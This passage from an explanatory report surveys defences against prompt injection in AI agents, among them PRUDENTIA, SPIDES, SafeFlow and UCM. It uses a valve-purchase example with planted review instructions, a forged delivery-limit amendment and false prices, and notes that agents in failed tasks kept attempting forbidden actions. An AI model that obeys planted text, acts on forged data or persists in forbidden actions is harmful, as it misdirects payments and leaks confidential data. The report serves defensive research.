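A system can ask a person to approve an action instead of refusing it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this changes how to judge information-flow control. Many products already ask for approval of every consequential action, so labels can save work by showing which actions don't need approval.

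The PRUDENTIA system adds three things to FIDES. It gives the planner the policies and the label of the planner's context, so the planner can look for a way to do the task without triggering a check. It requires the planner to justify any decision to read hidden text. It also lets the planner ask the user to endorse a document, which changes the document's label from U to T, instead of asking the user to approve each later action.

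Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list of ten tasks. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the user has to approve ten actions. With endorsement, the user makes one decision and the agent carries out all ten tasks, including any that an attacker wrote.

The table shows results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, which is now an old model. Approvals are totals over all the tasks each agent completed.

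| Agent | Approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%). These totals exclude failed tasks, in which agents often kept attempting forbidden actions, so a real user would see more approval requests.

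### Browser agents

An agent that uses a web browser is harder to control because a single page can mix text from several authors, and a click may open a link or delete an account. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask website operators to label the parts of their pages. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted.

In their example, a shop's page shows a product's price, a customer review with a planted instruction, and the user's saved payment card. The agent sees the price, but placeholders hide the review and the card number. If it inspects the card number, it may send data only to the shop after that, unless the user approves or the decision is based entirely on trusted data. If it inspects the review, it needs approval to click anything on a trusted site, where the user might have an account.

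The researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, and tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For attacks that planted instructions, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chose what a model did next once the text reached it. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, which completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, with an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task.

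The zero result depends partly on an ideal simulated user who refuses every unsafe request. When an attack used false data instead of an instruction, another language model judged whether the data had influenced the action, and the simulated user refused if it had. A real purchasing manager wouldn't know whether false data had influenced the action.

SPIDES also relies on operators to label their pages correctly. On a trusted site, any part without a label counts as trusted, so an operator who forgets to mark customer reviews as untrusted lets through any instructions planted in them. An operator can mark its own false claims as trusted. If Cedar's site is on the user's list, its false promise to deliver in 5 days instead of 12 gets the same label as a true one.

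### Workflows with several agents

When the purchasing workflow hands a job to a payments agent, the labels have to go with it. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) carries labels across messages, summaries and hand-offs, and records the connections in a graph. It holds irreversible actions, such as an email to an outsider, until it has checked the path that led to them. For example, one agent might read Birch's confidential quotation, a second rewrite it and a third prepare to email it to the attacker. Each step looks harmless to the agent doing it, but the graph shows that confidential data is about to leave the company.

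Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. Much of this testing involved harmful requests from users rather than poisoned documents. On the prompt injection benchmark, the rate fell from 71.8% to 11.8%. The system still completed 92.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 96.5% without a defence, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 4.6%.

To test how much the hand-offs between agents matter, Dai and colleagues let agents pass on only three of SafeFlow's seven labels. The average attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 22.8%. Attackers who knew about the defence and tried to hide labels, split the attack among agents or disguise the tools involved succeeded 22.7% of the time on average.

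Unlike FIDES, SafeFlow uses language models to assign its labels and reconstruct what each agent was doing. It then applies fixed rules to the models' output, so their mistakes affect its decisions. An attack can succeed if a model misses a label or the record lacks a link between two steps. Planted text can also influence the models directly. False claims of authorisation in retrieved documents raised the attack success rate from 12.7% to 15.4%.

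A company would also need to choose its labels carefully. The seven default labels don't include a separate one for payments. A set of 14 does, and using it reduced attack success to 8.9% but raised the false alarm rate from 5.9% to 7.4%.

### Which aims each defence stops

The experiments didn't test the attacker's five aims separately, but the designs suggest how each defence would do against them.

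| Attacker's aim | Root Query Anchoring | CaMeL | FIDES and SPIDES | SafeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the goal | Makes it harder | Stops it | Stop the resulting actions, but not a misleading report | Usually stops the actions it covers |
| Add a subgoal, such as leaking quotations | Makes it harder | Stops it | Stop the leak | Usually stops the leak |
| Change a decision criterion | Little effect if the criterion seems relevant | Stops it only if the rules come from trusted sources | Stop it only if the false rule has an untrusted label | Little effect |
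| Redirect searches | Its main purpose | Stops new searches, but retrieved names can still fill in planned ones | Limited effect, since agents can usually keep searching | Little effect |
| Change the choice of tool | Little effect | Stops it | Stop it if the tool has consequences | Depends on the tool |

These answers depend on the labels being correct and, where a person must approve an action, on that person deciding correctly. A company could combine the methods, using Root Query Anchoring to protect research that ends in a report, where there may be no action to block, and label checks to protect whatever the workflow does afterwards.

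Attacks that change a criterion are the hardest to stop because they don't require a new step, an unusual tool or a leak. With the forged amendment, the workflow still looks up the delivery limit, compares the suppliers and pays the winner, as the manager asked.

### Acting on facts from outsiders

A strict rule against acting on untrusted data would stop most legitimate purchases. CaMeL's fixed plan can handle the valve order because the steps are the same whichever supplier is chosen. But the choice depends on prices the suppliers provided, so the payee's name is labelled U (untrusted). The payment then fails a check that requires a trusted payee, even if every price is accurate.

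Relaxing the rule lets accurate prices through along with false ones. FIDES can relax it by restricting the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no", or to one item from a fixed list. The policy can then allow an action based on that answer, because the answer cannot contain an instruction such as one to email the company's contacts.

It has plenty of room for a decision, though. A choice among *n* options carries at most this much information:

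$$\log_2 n\ \text{bits}$$

A choice among three suppliers carries only about 1.6 bits, but that is enough to decide who gets a $230,000 order. Asking yes-or-no questions doesn't help much. If planted reports make the model answer "no" when asked whether Alder's certificate is valid, and "no" again for Birch's, Cedar is the only supplier left. A field that accepts only whole numbers also accepts the forged delivery limit of 14.

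Zverev and colleagues tested a defence of this kind, UCM, which hides untrusted text but shows the planner short answers in a fixed format. UCM stopped every planted instruction. When the attacker planted false data instead, 43% to 63% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The test used only six such attacks, each run five times per model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but they are clearly above zero.

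Narrow fields therefore defend well against commands but poorly against false facts, so the system needs another source of trust to decide whether a value is fit to use.

### Endorsement by a trusted check

One source is a check that the attacker can't influence. If a value passes, the system changes its label from U to T. The check has to suit the field:

| Field | Check before the workflow may use it |
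|---|---|
| Delivery limit | It comes from a policy signed by the purchasing director |
| Price | It matches a quotation signed by the supplier |
| Certificate | The safety body's own register confirms it |
| Payee | The supplier is in the company's register |
| Account number | The workflow copies it from that register, never from a document |

The first check stops the forged amendment, and the second stops the false price of $38. The workflow can still read the comparison article, but the article can no longer determine any of these fields. The checks also avoid much of the downside of a strict rule, because an honest quotation from Birch can pass.

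A weak check could be worse than none, because it would label a planted document as trusted. Costa and colleagues say a system might raise a document's trust level after a classifier finds no planted instructions in it, but they warn against weakening the guarantees too much. The forged amendment could easily pass such a classifier.

Exceptions also need to be easy to find. Garby and colleagues criticise FIDES's allowance for short answers because a reviewer can't tell whether an answer was a legitimate exception or an attack. In their system, a program must use an explicit command to endorse a value, so a reviewer can examine every place where untrusted data becomes trusted. Endorsing a value's integrity doesn't change who may read it, so a confirmed price from Birch would still be confidential.

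Some facts cannot be suitably checked. There may be no official record of which valves fail least often, and a reviewer may be honest but unknown to the company. The workflow can report such evidence to the manager, but if the company's policy lets it pay based on that evidence, the company accepts the risk that the evidence is false.

### The cost of human approval

The remaining option is to ask a person to approve the action. At SPIDES's average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, a company that completes 50 tasks a day would have to answer 92 requests a day. Kolluri and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve actions without considering them. Reducing the number of requests therefore helps security as well as convenience.

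Sending the manager fewer approval requests won't help if the manager can't see what is wrong with them. Suppose the workflow asks for approval to pay Cedar $230,000 because only Cedar can deliver in time. The supplier is real, the amount is right and the reason follows from the rule, so a careful manager might well approve.

Kolluri and colleagues suggest that requests should show the labels and origins of the data behind an action, but leave the design to future work. For the valve order, the most useful detail would be that the 14-day limit comes from a file a clerk saved from an outside email. The manager could then call the purchasing director before paying.
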